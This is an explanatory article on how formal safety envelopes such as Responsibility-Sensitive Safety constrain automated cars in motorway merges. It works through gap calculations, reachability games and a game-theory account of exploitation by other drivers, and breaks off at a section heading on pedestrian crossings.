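# When Formal Safety Envelopes Prevent Agents from Negotiating and Cooperating

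## What safety envelopes are and how road users negotiate without words

A formal safety envelope is a set of hard limits that keeps a machine out of states that could lead to a collision, under stated assumptions about how everyone else behaves. Engineers build such limits into driverless cars, aircraft and mobile robots. On the road, the limits can conflict with ordinary driving, for example at the end of a slip road in dense traffic.

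Suppose a car is nearing the end of a road and must merge into a lane where traffic moves at cycling pace, with a car's length or two between bumpers. No gap is long enough to enter while leaving everyone a comfortable distance, but human drivers still manage to merge. The driver indicates, matches the lane's speed, picks a spot ahead of one particular car and drifts towards the line. If the car behind that spot eases off, the gap grows and the driver merges. If it closes up, the driver drops back and tries the next one. A successful merge therefore uses a safe gap that did not exist when the driver started signalling, and that opened because another driver agreed to make room.

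Suppose a computer drives the same car, and its software must never put the car where a collision could follow if the driver behind sped up or the driver in front braked hard. The gap is too short, so the limits forbid entering it. Depending on how the engineers drew them, the limits may also forbid drifting towards the line, in which case the driver behind has less reason to make room. The car could sit at the end of the slip road for a long time. The designers of the best-known safety envelope for cars take roughly the opposite view of limits. They argue that a car can drive boldly up to the point where danger begins when it is clear exactly where that point is.

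### Envelope, guarantee and filter

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against hitting walls, but no driver could stop it in time. A useful limit therefore has to exclude both collisions and every state from which the brakes and steering can no longer prevent one. The remaining states form the safe set, and a safety envelope marks them out in terms of distance, speed or permitted action.

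In practice an envelope often covers less than the whole safe set. *Safe AI* (2022) describes envelopes as under-approximations that include the states engineers know to be safe and exclude both the known dangers and the states nobody has yet worked out. A car outside its envelope may therefore be in no danger. An envelope is conservative when it forbids actions that would have been safe. It is permissive when it forbids little beyond what safety under its assumptions requires. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define permissiveness as a system's freedom to operate without violating its safety constraints. An envelope can be as permissive as its assumptions allow and still be conservative on an actual road, because it assumes worse driving than occurs there.

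In this literature, a guarantee is a proof that, if the listed assumptions hold, a stated failure cannot happen, or happens with at most a stated probability. Assumptions about other people are unavoidable. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a crash if the vehicles on every side swerve into it, and in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car forbidden ever to be in such a position could not leave the car park. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) compares the assumptions to contracts, which each road user keeps and expects the others to keep. The worst-case assumption is the most dangerous behaviour that the contract allows for. For example, the car in front may make an emergency stop but will not stop instantly. The proof no longer applies if the driver in front does something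 worse than that or, as Hobbs and colleagues stress, if the real car differs greatly from its mathematical model.

The choice of worst case also affects how the car drives when nothing goes wrong. Koopman and colleagues observe that safe following distances on an icy hill and on a flat, dry road differ so much that people would probably not want to use a vehicle with a single worst-case setting for both.

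Engineers usually enforce the envelope with a separate piece of software. A planner, which may be a neural network too complex for anyone to verify, works out how to reach the destination and repeatedly proposes how much to accelerate or steer. A safety filter checks each proposed action before it takes effect and either passes or alters it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the car within the safe set, and an intervention scheme that overrides the planner when the monitor rejects its proposal. On the slip road, the planner might propose steering slightly towards the motorway lane. The monitor allows this if the fallback, perhaps braking within the car's own lane, would still avoid a collision afterwards under the worst-case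 assumption.

Filters differ in how abruptly they intervene. Some leave the planner alone until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, then hand control to the fallback. Others compute, at every step, the safe action closest to the one the planner proposed. Wang and colleagues describe switching to the fallback as the least restrictive method in principle, but say it can produce erratic motion when the planner keeps driving towards the edge. Merging largely consists of driving towards that edge, and the driver behind may find erratic motion hard to interpret.

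The same arrangement works well where there is nobody to negotiate with. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues present this system as a filter on the pilot's own commands. Other drivers, unlike the ground, sometimes move aside, and a filter that treats them as fixed obstacles leaves out the responses a merge depends on. Hobbs and colleagues also count it a strength that the filter works with any planner. That is a drawback for negotiation, because the filter receives a steering command with no indication that the movement is meant to ask another driver for room.

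Three main families of method supply the envelope.

- Distance rules set minimum gaps between road users and prescribe a response when a gap becomes too short; the best known belong to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, with a formula that takes in speeds, response time and braking rates.
- Reachability analysis computes, from what each party can do, the states from which the car can no longer rule out a collision.
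- Control barrier functions limit how quickly the car may approach the edge of the safe set.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also lists predictive filters, which accept a command only if the system could still carry out a backup manoeuvre afterwards and reach a safe state.

### Negotiating by movement

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, count road users as interacting when their behaviour appears to be influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. Road users can communicate explicitly by flashing their headlights, waving or indicating. In implicit negotiation, they settle who goes first through movement, timing and position, without an explicit message. Markkula and colleagues review work that draws on the philosophy of language, in which positioning a car can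 act as a request (let me in) or a promise (you go first), much as uttering a sentence can.

A driver at a junction creeps forward to show that they intend to go, one who needs to change lanes drifts towards the line, and one willing to let someone in slows a little to offer a gap. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of how automated vehicles share information, gives slight deceleration as its example of a movement that signals yielding. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the researcher Barry Brown calls driving slowly or quickly to show one's intentions a fundamental skill, and says computers struggle with this kind of social interaction.

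A road user who sends such a signal then has to interpret the response. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) models each driver as forming a probabilistic estimate of what the other will do next, based on the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with speed perceived imperfectly. Responses are often ambiguous, since a driver who slows down may be making room or looking at a phone. A driver can deal with this ambiguity by advancing in small, reversible steps, because the other driver's reaction to each step provides a little more evidence before the next.

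*Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (Goto and Eder, 2023) divides merging in congested traffic into five phases. First, the merging car approaches, still out of sight of the driver already in the lane. Second, it comes into view and picks a space. Third, it shows its intention, while the other driver decides whether to make room. Fourth, it changes lanes, or gives up if the gap is still too small. Fifth, the two cars gradually adjust the distance between them.

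Signalling an intention and completing the manoeuvre therefore fall in different phases, and an envelope could treat them differently. It might forbid the car from entering a short gap but still let it signal its intention to merge by indicating, matching speed and moving towards the line. The final phase is harder to accommodate because human drivers leave some of the distance to be adjusted after the merge, and an envelope that requires the full safe distance at the moment of entry prevents the car from doing this.

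Asking for space can turn into forcing others to give it. Assertive driving claims space or priority but leaves the other party able to respond safely. Aggressive driving takes that ability away, so the other driver has to brake hard or crash. A drift towards the line is assertive if the driver behind can refuse by holding speed. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations. They read it as imposing a duty not to drive aggressively and granting a permission to drive assertively. In their view, the boundary between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Because assertive driving is permitted but not required, a car that never pressed for a gap could comply perfectly with those rules.

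Such a car would be safe but make no progress. Safety means that nothing bad happens, and progress means that something good eventually happens. A parked car is safe but makes no progress. Similarly, a proof that a car will never cause a collision doesn't show that it will ever join the motorway. Freezing happens when a single car stops because its planner classifies every available movement as unsafe. In a deadlock, several agents all stay safe but none can make progress. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find that one of RSS's rules, "Right-of-way is given, not taken," could lead to deadlock. As written, it forbids taking priority but doesn't require anyone to give it, so they add a duty on the whole group to let somebody through.

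### The claim and its rival

The claim that formal safety envelopes prevent agents from negotiating and cooperating has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

Part of the problem is that the envelope removes useful actions. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, warn that an automated car that ignores how cooperative other drivers are may never merge into dense traffic on a road with priority. Their warning concerns cars that follow priority rules and make simple predictions such as constant speed, but it also applies to any envelope whose worst case assumes that other drivers won't yield. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, attributes the problem more specifically to conventional filters treating the robot's uncertainty about other people as fixed, even though the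 robot will learn more during the encounter. Such a filter keeps guarding against sudden acceleration by the driver behind even after that driver has clearly braked to make room.

Separately, the envelope may make the car's remaining signals less believable. A signal persuades partly because of what the sender might do next. If drivers learn that a certain make of car always pulls back unless the gap is already long, they can infer little from its drift towards the line about whether it will come across. The filter can also garble the signal by cutting a drift short or mixing it with braking. But a driver who makes room out of courtesy only needs to understand the request, so an indicator and a steady position may be enough.

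Other road users may also take advantage of a car they expect to yield, and even a perfectly clear signal is of little use to such a car. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by choosing the best reply to an agent's known way of acting. If a car is known to give way, the best reply may be to close the gap. The game of chicken is a stark version of this, in which each driver does best by going while the other gives way. A filter that learns about other people as it goes still has this problem, because they may try to mislead it. Hu considers an opponent who moves so as to keep the robot unsure what kind of road user it has met.

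From the start, RSS has included the rival claim that clear limits allow confident driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so the model has to assume a reasonable one. They wanted an agile car, and rejected as over-cautious the idea that a car changing lanes should wait for a gap it can enter without disturbing anyone else. RSS therefore relies, at least in its aims, on other drivers to adjust. A car also has considerable freedom inside the envelope. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in a case study of RSS that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its mechanical limits, and must make the prescribed response only when it is no longer at that distance.

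Hobbs and colleagues argue that separating the planner from the filter lets designers avoid the common trade-off between performance and safety, since the planner can pursue the task while the filter handles danger. Other road users may benefit too. Hasuo requires the car to keep the same contract it relies on, so that others can count on it when they plan their own movements, and a predictable car ought to be easier to cooperate with.

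Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the harder they assume the car in front can brake, the more cases the envelope's guarantee covers and the more defensively the car drives. At the extreme, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, accepts that its rules can sacrifice comfort and progress. He asks for more permissive rules, including ones under which a blinking indicator changes other drivers' responsibilities toward the car.

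Both claims could be right, because they rest on different comparisons. An envelope rules out some moves that a skilled human driver could make. But it may also allow some that the same planner couldn't make without it, because the car's makers might then have to keep the planner overly cautious by other means.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers can calculate exactly what a given guarantee forbids in a given merge, and they can use bargaining theory to work out what a shrewd driver would gain from a car that gives way. But neither method shows how often such merges occur or how shrewd real drivers are. Recordings of human traffic can show whether people routinely enter gaps that an envelope would forbid, but not how the same people would treat a car that had the envelope. A short gap may also have been dangerous even if the driver entered it without a collision.

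In simulation, researchers can run the same merge with the filter on and off, and can study whether several robots that all obey envelopes end up in deadlock. The results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that a simulator that matches reality for one driving style may fail for another, because the new style may confuse people in ways the simulator does not model. Experiments with people capture real reactions, so they can test whether anyone believes a robot's signals or takes advantage of its caution, but volunteers in a driving simulator risk very little. Driverless cars in service meet people who have something to lose and time to learn how the cars behave. But when one of those cars stops abruptly at a junction, a bystander's video is unlikely to reveal whether the filter, the planner or the sensors caused the stop.

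## Calculating what a worst-case guarantee forbids in a motorway merge

RSS is a convenient envelope to check by hand, because on a single lane its guarantee comes down to one distance. Suppose one car follows another. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. The safe distance is the shortest gap at which it still stops in time. In slightly lighter notation than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, it is

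$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B} \,\right]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ (rho) is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b$ or more, while the front car brakes at no more than $B$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. The plus sign on the bracket turns a negative result into zero.

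### The proper response and the proof

A safe distance is only useful with a rule for what to do when it is lost. RSS calls this rule the proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds after the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. It must then brake at $b$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while it is too close.

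The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Either the gap stays safe forever, or at some moment it shrinks to exactly $d_{\min}$. The rear car then makes the proper response, and the definition of $d_{\min}$ ensures that it can't reach the car in front. The episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the argument starts again from there. Hasuo explains that one formula is enough because only two moments need checking. As long as the front car can brake harder than the rear car has to, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car comes to rest.

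Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes and to junctions, guided by five rules that they describe as common sense:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Wait for others to give you right of way, even when it is yours.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

If everyone responds properly, no one collides.

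The proof treats road users in pairs. A car calculates separately how hard it must brake for each neighbour, then applies the hardest braking required. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if the rules also told a front car to speed up slightly when someone approached fast from behind, since the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. That rules out a duty to make room by speeding up. A duty to make room by slowing down would fit the scheme, because braking requirements never contradict each other, but RSS omits it by choice.

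### One merge at 25 metres per second

Suppose traffic in a motorway lane is moving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and an automated car on the slip road has matched that speed. *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Ioannou and Monteiro, 2020), a report for California's transport department, calculates the length of road a lane change needs by adding a safe gap to the new follower, the length of the car, and a safe gap to the new leader. The same calculation can use RSS distances as the safe gaps. The parameter values here are illustrative.

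For the human driver behind, take a response time of 1 second, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², with the automated car in front braking at up to 8 m/s²:

$$25 + 1 + \frac{27^2}{8} - \frac{25^2}{16} \approx 78 \text{ m}$$

The automated car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so the gap it needs ahead is

$$12.5 + 0.25 + \frac{26^2}{12} - \frac{25^2}{16} \approx 30 \text{ m}$$

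The merge needs a gap of about 113 m, including 5 m for the merging car. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, a car passes every two seconds, which at 25 m/s leaves an average of 45 m between bumpers. Slower traffic doesn't help much, because at 10 m/s the merge still needs about 37 m and the same flow leaves 15 m.

Some gaps are much longer than average, and if cars arrived at random, just under one in ten would be long enough. But a car that has matched the lane's speed stays beside the same gap, and has to speed up or drop back to reach another before the slip road ends. If it runs out of road and stops, it needs more room behind it, about 117 m, because it no longer moves forward while the follower brakes.

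The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Gap behind (m) | Gap ahead (m) | Total with a 5 m car (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 78 | 30 | 113 |
| Human responds in 0.5 s, not 1 s | 58 | 30 | 93 |
| Human responds in 2 s | 120 | 30 | 155 |
| Human never accelerates | 64 | 30 | 99 |
| Human brakes at 6 m/s², not 4 | 48 | 30 | 83 |
| Automated car responds in 0.2 s, not 0.5 s | 78 | 20 | 103 |
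| Automated car brakes at 7 m/s², not 6 | 78 | 22 | 105 |
| Front cars may brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 86 | 38 | 129 |

None of these changes brings the total near 45 m. Improving the automated car helps least. Even if it responded instantly and braked as hard as the car in front, the merge would need 83 m, because the human driver behind would still need 78 m.

The starting values may also understate the gap the automated car needs ahead of it. Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response and 4 m/s² for braking, reasoning that the proper response should be comfortable. These values would raise the gap ahead from 30 m to about 50 m. Ioannou and Monteiro note that tyres have less grip left for braking while the car is steering, so they cut the car's assumed braking from 8 to 4 m/s² during the lane change. Braking at 4 m/s² in the worked merge would raise the gap ahead to 58 m.

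Nearly all of the 113 m is needed only in case of an emergency stop. If the leading car held its speed, the automated car would never have to brake. The follower could then accelerate for a full second before reacting, and a gap of 1.5 m behind the automated car would be enough. The whole merge would fit into about 7 m. So a driver who slips into a 45-metre gap is relying mainly on nobody ahead braking violently in the few seconds before everyone has spread out again. The courtesy of the driver behind affects whether the gap gets longer more than whether it is safe.

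Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) did a similar calculation in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, using speeds and gaps recorded on the US-101 motorway. Traffic moved at 22 to 30 mph, and merging gaps averaged between 27 and 43 m in three 15-minute periods. A safe merge needed 76 to 94 m if the leader braked to a stop while the follower accelerated, and 41 to 52 m if only the leader braked. They conclude that RSS-style worst-case planning is not feasible there.

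Their conclusion is solid under very cautious assumptions but much less so under moderate ones, because the numbers depend heavily on the follower's reaction time. They set it at 2.5 seconds, the 95th percentile for human drivers. In the harsher case, the follower also accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout that time and gains 7.5 m/s before reacting, which is extreme in slow traffic. With the 1.5 seconds they treat as typical elsewhere, the gap required in the milder case would shrink by 10 to 13 m. The merge would then just fit the average gap in the two faster periods, but the average gap in the slowest period would still be about 4 m too short.

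### What the car may do before it enters

Under RSS a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. A car on the slip road beside a short gap is already too close lengthways, so what it may do depends on the sideways distance. To find the safe value, suppose that both cars swerve towards each other during the response time and then both stop moving sideways. A car that starts with sideways speed $v$ towards the other covers

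$$s(v) = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now sideways acceleration and braking. The safe distance is $s(v_1) + s(v_2)$ plus a small margin for the wobble in any car's path.

For illustration, assume a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. Two cars that are 1.8 m wide and centred in 3.6-metre lanes have 1.8 m between their sides. If the automated car drifts towards the line at 0.5 m/s, it needs a gap of 1.2 m, so it may start drifting but must drift more slowly as it gets closer. If it isn't moving sideways, it needs only 0.45 m. The sideways test alone would therefore let it sit with its near wheels slightly over the line, though traffic law might forbid this. If it gets too close, its proper response is to stop moving sideways, and it may stay where it is.

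The car may still signal for room by drifting to the line and waiting there. The envelope forbids only moving across while the gap is short. It also makes the drift less convincing, because the car may not drift at 1 m/s from the centre of its lane, which would need 2.3 m of sideways room. In the lane change that Ioannou and Monteiro model, 3.6 m in five seconds, the sideways speed reaches about 1.4 m/s halfway through. An attentive driver behind might therefore learn to tell the slower, permitted drift from a real lane change.

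If the driver behind makes room by slowing at 1 m/s² to 20 m/s, while the other two cars stay at 25 m/s, the slower follower needs only 42 m and the total gap required falls to about 77 m. The actual gap grows to that length after about nine seconds, by which time the automated car has covered about 225 m. This fairly small reduction in speed is enough to make the merge provably safe, if the slip road is long enough and the driver keeps making room.

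RSS as published requires the same distances whether or not the merging car is indicating. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), an extension of RSS for motorway merges, defines cooperative and non-cooperative merging separately. It notes that human drivers cooperate using indicators and horns, and it sets out responses that both cars must follow. Ioannou and Monteiro would replace these signals with a radio message, after which the car that will end up behind drops back as though the merging car were already in front of it. Under both proposals, the merging car can count on the other car to make room.

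### Testing the case for RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend RSS to allow bolder driving than the rule they reject, under which a car must never disturb anyone else. RSS lets a car enter a road without priority as long as the driver with priority can stop in time. They call this permission crucial in dense traffic.

The worked merge gives this claim mixed support. Suppose a car pulls out from a standstill into the 25 m/s lane and accelerates at 2 m/s². It would need a gap of about 156 m to leave the driver behind completely undisturbed, while RSS requires 117 m, so RSS is the more permissive rule. At matched speeds the order reverses. If everyone carries on as before, a gap barely longer than the car leaves the driver behind undisturbed, but RSS requires 113 m. The rule rejected as over-cautious is far more permissive than RSS in this case because it makes no provision for an emergency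 stop.

Another of their own examples counts against the starting values. When they discuss hidden obstacles, they reject an assumption that would force a car at 30 m/s to keep about 45 m from the car ahead, because motorway drivers commonly keep much less. The worked merge requires 78 m behind the automated car at a lower speed. The 30 m it requires ahead of the automated car comfortably passes the same test.

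They would answer that the parameters are wrong and that regulators should set reasonable ones. They allow different values for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. Weast (2020), writing from Intel, which had bought Mobileye, adds in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that the values should follow local driving culture.

Sensible parameters would help. In the worked example, a driver 45 m behind the next car is breaking the 78-metre rule before anyone tries to merge. If regulators assumed that people brake at 6 m/s², the required distance would drop to 48 m, close to what the traffic keeps. But the merge would still need 83 m, since the new car takes up space and needs a gap of its own. Whatever the parameters, traffic that moves at matched speeds and keeps only the required distance has no room for another car until someone opens a gap. Regulators can reduce how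 much space other drivers have to make, but the merging car still depends on them to make it. Shorter required distances also leave more real emergencies outside the guarantee.

Weast concedes that the manoeuvres people use to create space in traffic are "often provably unsafe", yet mostly end without a crash. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) compared a strategy that negotiates for priority with one based on RSS, using 10,000 simulated lane changes designed to test failed negotiations. The negotiating cars completed more lane changes, and the difference in safety was not significant. At 600 vehicles an hour, both strategies were safe in every run. This is some evidence that negotiation lets a car make some of the merges a worst-case guarantee forbids, with little loss of safety. However, simulated traffic may contain few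 of the violent stops that the 113 m is meant to cover, so the result is better evidence about ordinary merges than about the guarantee.

### The merge as a game against a worst-case opponent

RSS fixes in advance how each car will behave in an emergency. Reachability analysis can start from a more general question: from which states can the car avoid a collision whatever the other driver does? It treats the encounter as a game in which the other driver is trying to cause a crash. Hu gives the version for time divided into steps, the discrete Isaacs equation:

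$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e \in U^e}\ \min_{u^o \in U^o}\ V\big(f(x, u^e, u^o)\big) \right\}$$

The state $x$ lists the position and speed of each car. The safety margin $g(x)$ could be the distance between the two cars, defined to be negative once they have collided. Our car picks an action $u^e$ from its set of available actions $U^e$, the opponent picks $u^o$ from $U^o$, and $f$ gives the state one step later. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from $x$ onwards if our car acts as well as possible and the opponent acts as badly for us as possible.

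Suppose the gap is 10 m and our car can either brake or hold its speed. If it brakes, the worst reply eventually reduces the margin to 3 m. If it holds its speed, the worst reply reduces it to −2 m, which means a collision. These two values are the inner minimums, and the maximum of them is 3, which corresponds to braking. The outer minimum is the smaller of this 3 and the present margin of 10, so $V(x)$ is 3. It is needed because a safe future can't undo a collision that has already happened. Since $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, a computer can start with $V = g$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle, looking one step further ahead each time.

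The maximal safe set is the set of all states where $V(x)$ is zero or more. A filter that uses this whole set is as permissive as a guarantee against that opponent can be, but it can still forbid every merge. If the follower may do anything its car is physically capable of, and our car cannot leave the lane, no finite gap is safe, because the leader could stop and the follower could keep coming.

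The equation also cannot represent persuasion. The opponent's set $U^o$ is the same whether or not our car has indicated, and drifting towards the line changes our position but not what the other driver might do next. The equation even lets the opponent choose after seeing our move.

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, show that several well-known envelopes are variants of this game. Leaving response times aside, they obtain RSS by restricting each car to a single prescribed braking manoeuvre. A more pessimistic variant replaces the maximum with a minimum, as if both cars were trying to collide. Designers can instead assume the other driver will maximise safety, but the guarantee then depends on that driver's cooperation.

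Leung and colleagues also use the sets of actions to assign responsibility. In their motorway merge, the car already in the lane has tighter limits on steering and acceleration, because it shouldn't be equally responsible for avoiding a collision. The merging car keeps full control of its steering and acceleration but has a lower top speed. The resulting boundary between safe and unsafe states is quite different from the one with equal limits, and reflects the merging car's duty to leave enough space when it cuts in front of faster traffic. Restricting the opponent's actions can only enlarge the safe set, and restricting our own can only shrink it. But the game still treats the driver in the lane as an attacker, though a weaker one. The limits assign responsibility for taking care but don't represent any willingness to make room. Leung and colleagues chose some of their limits by hand and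 suggest learning them from data.

### Where the excess caution comes from

An envelope can forbid a safe merge for several reasons, which need different remedies. One is the range of behaviour it assumes of others. This range is the set $U^o$ in the game, and in RSS it is set by the follower's response time, acceleration and braking. In the worked merge, assuming that the follower won't accelerate shortens the required gap by 14 m, and assuming that it brakes harder shortens the gap by 30 m. The direct remedy is to assume a narrower range of behaviour, but the guarantee then covers fewer cases.

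Approximation error comes from the calculation. Hu puts the practical limit for solving the equation on a grid at about seven variables. Leung and colleagues describe two cars with five: their relative position in two directions, their relative heading and their two speeds. Any merge into a gap involves a third car, which would bring the total to nine. Engineers therefore treat the cars in pairs, simplify the formulas or train a neural network to estimate $V$, and then keep a margin in case the estimate is wrong. If they require $V$ to be above some positive threshold everywhere, the car loses room to manoeuvre even where the estimate was good. It also loses room when the calculation simplifies its own options. Hasuo notes that the basic RSS rule is based only on braking, and that allowing the car to swerve as well makes the required condition much weaker. Better computation can recover this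 lost room without requiring the car to trust other drivers more.

The last source, which Hu identifies in conventional filters, is that they ignore what the car will learn during the encounter. In the Isaacs equation, the set $U^o$ therefore stays just as wide however clearly the follower has yielded. Filters that learn during the encounter can narrow this set.

In the worked merge, suppose the follower has begun to ease off but is still travelling at close to 25 m/s. If the car can rule out the follower accelerating, the required gap behind falls from 78 m to 64 m. If the driver's behaviour also showed that they were alert enough to respond in half a second, the gap would fall to about 52 m. The rest depends on reaction time and brakes, and knowing that the driver is willing to help does not reduce it.

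## What bargaining theory predicts for an agent known to give way

A merging car often needs another driver to make room, and a car at a crossing may need people to let it through. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple model of these encounters. It predicts that if people know a car will always give way, they will always go first. This prediction depends on assumptions about what people know and want, some of which are doubtful on real roads.

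### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two parties want the same space at the same time. Each chooses to go or to yield without knowing the other's choice. In the table, your payoff comes first and $C$ is the loss from a collision.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| You go | +1, −1 | −C, −C |

Your best choice depends on how likely the other party is to go. If they go with probability $q$, your expected payoffs are

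$$\text{go: } (1-q)\cdot 1 - qC \qquad\qquad \text{yield: } (1-q)\cdot 0 - q$$

Going and yielding have the same expected payoff when $1 - q - qC = -q$, which gives $q = 1/C$. Going is better if the other party goes less often than that, and yielding is better if they go more often.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one party always goes and the other always yields. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each party goes with probability $1/C$.

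With $C = 100$, each party in the mixed equilibrium goes once in a hundred encounters and has an expected payoff of −0.01. If one party is known to always yield, the other goes every time, so the yielding party gets −1 and the other gets +1.

Avoiding this leads to occasional collisions. Both parties go in one encounter in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). A driver who had one such contest a day would crash about once in 27 years. A fleet with a million contests a day would have 100 collisions a day, which no operator could accept.

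A serious crash is worse than losing 100 turns. If $C$ were a million, both would go only once in a trillion encounters, and the same fleet would have a collision about once every 2,700 years. But nobody could observe a one-in-a-million chance of going, so it probably wouldn't influence anyone. Even that small chance would break a guarantee that the car never causes such a collision.

In this model, a car that always gives way loses out itself, but the two cars' combined payoff is higher than in the mixed equilibrium. When one car always yields and the other always goes, nobody crashes and the payoffs add up to zero. In the mixed equilibrium, they add up to −0.02.

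Private information can make drivers as unpredictable to each other as if they chose at random. A driver knows how much of a hurry they are in, and the other party doesn't. If each driver goes only on their most urgent 1% of occasions, the other party faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium.

Private information can also make bargaining fail. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that a party unsure about the other must weigh the benefit of demanding more against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two parties' demands are incompatible. On the road, this happens when two drivers in a hurry each guess that the other isn't. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable AI may not prevent them. A car that everyone knows will yield avoids this failure because the other party doesn't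 have to guess.

### Commitment and credible signals

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a party can gain by limiting its own options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his earlier remark that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent". In chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer yield. If the other driver sees this in time to react, their best reply is to yield, so the first driver gets +1 and nobody crashes.

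A safety filter also limits a car's options, but a filter that always stops the car when someone else goes commits it to the losing side. Hammond and colleagues note that the power to commit generally helps an agent that uses it carefully, but that others can exploit an inflexible commitment to cooperate. In chicken, a car would need only a weak commitment to going. If it could convince others that it would go slightly more often than once in $C$ encounters, anyone who did the calculation would yield every time, but the filter keeps its probability of going at zero.

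A car can also try to influence others by how it moves. In *Space Invaders* (2020), Camara and Fox describe driving deliberately close to a pedestrian as a way of telling them to yield, and keeping a larger distance as a way of inviting them to cross. Driving close is persuasive as a threat only if an agent that did not mean to go would avoid doing it. Creeping forward can meet this condition when a human driver does it, because the driver may get hit if the other party doesn't react, and someone who didn't intend to go would be reluctant to take that risk.

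Creeping forward carries almost no risk for a car whose filter will always stop it in time, so there is little reason for the car not to do it at every junction, whether or not it could follow through. A driver who knows about the filter can therefore infer that the car is trying to go, but not that it will. That may be enough to make a courteous driver wait, but it gives a selfish driver no reason to.

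### The argument premise by premise

Applied to a car with a safety filter, the argument has six premises:

1. The car and another road user want the same space, and each would rather go first.
2. Whenever the other road user goes, the filter makes the car yield.
3. The other road user recognises the car and knows that it will yield.
4. The other road user picks whatever gives them the best payoff.
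5. Nothing that happens later rewards or punishes that choice.
6. No rule about priority changes what the other road user does.

Together these imply that the car loses every contest, but not that it freezes, because the other road user eventually clears the space. How long the car waits depends on how many people are competing for that space.

Suppose that pedestrians reach a crossing at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, that all of them go first, and that the car needs $g$ clear seconds to get across. Its average wait is

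$$\frac{e^{\lambda g} - 1}{\lambda} - g$$

A car that always yields waits much longer on a crowded street than on a quiet one. If it needs five seconds to pass and a pedestrian arrives every ten seconds on average, it waits about 1.5 seconds. With a pedestrian every two seconds it waits about 17 seconds, and with one every second it waits well over two minutes. Camara and Fox (2022) warn in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that automated vehicles would make no progress in busy areas if all pedestrians took advantage of them.

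The premise about the filter is also weaker than it may look, because filters differ in how much they forbid, and research on learning agents includes a proof that even a perfect filter need not make an agent exploitable.

### Pedestrians at crossings

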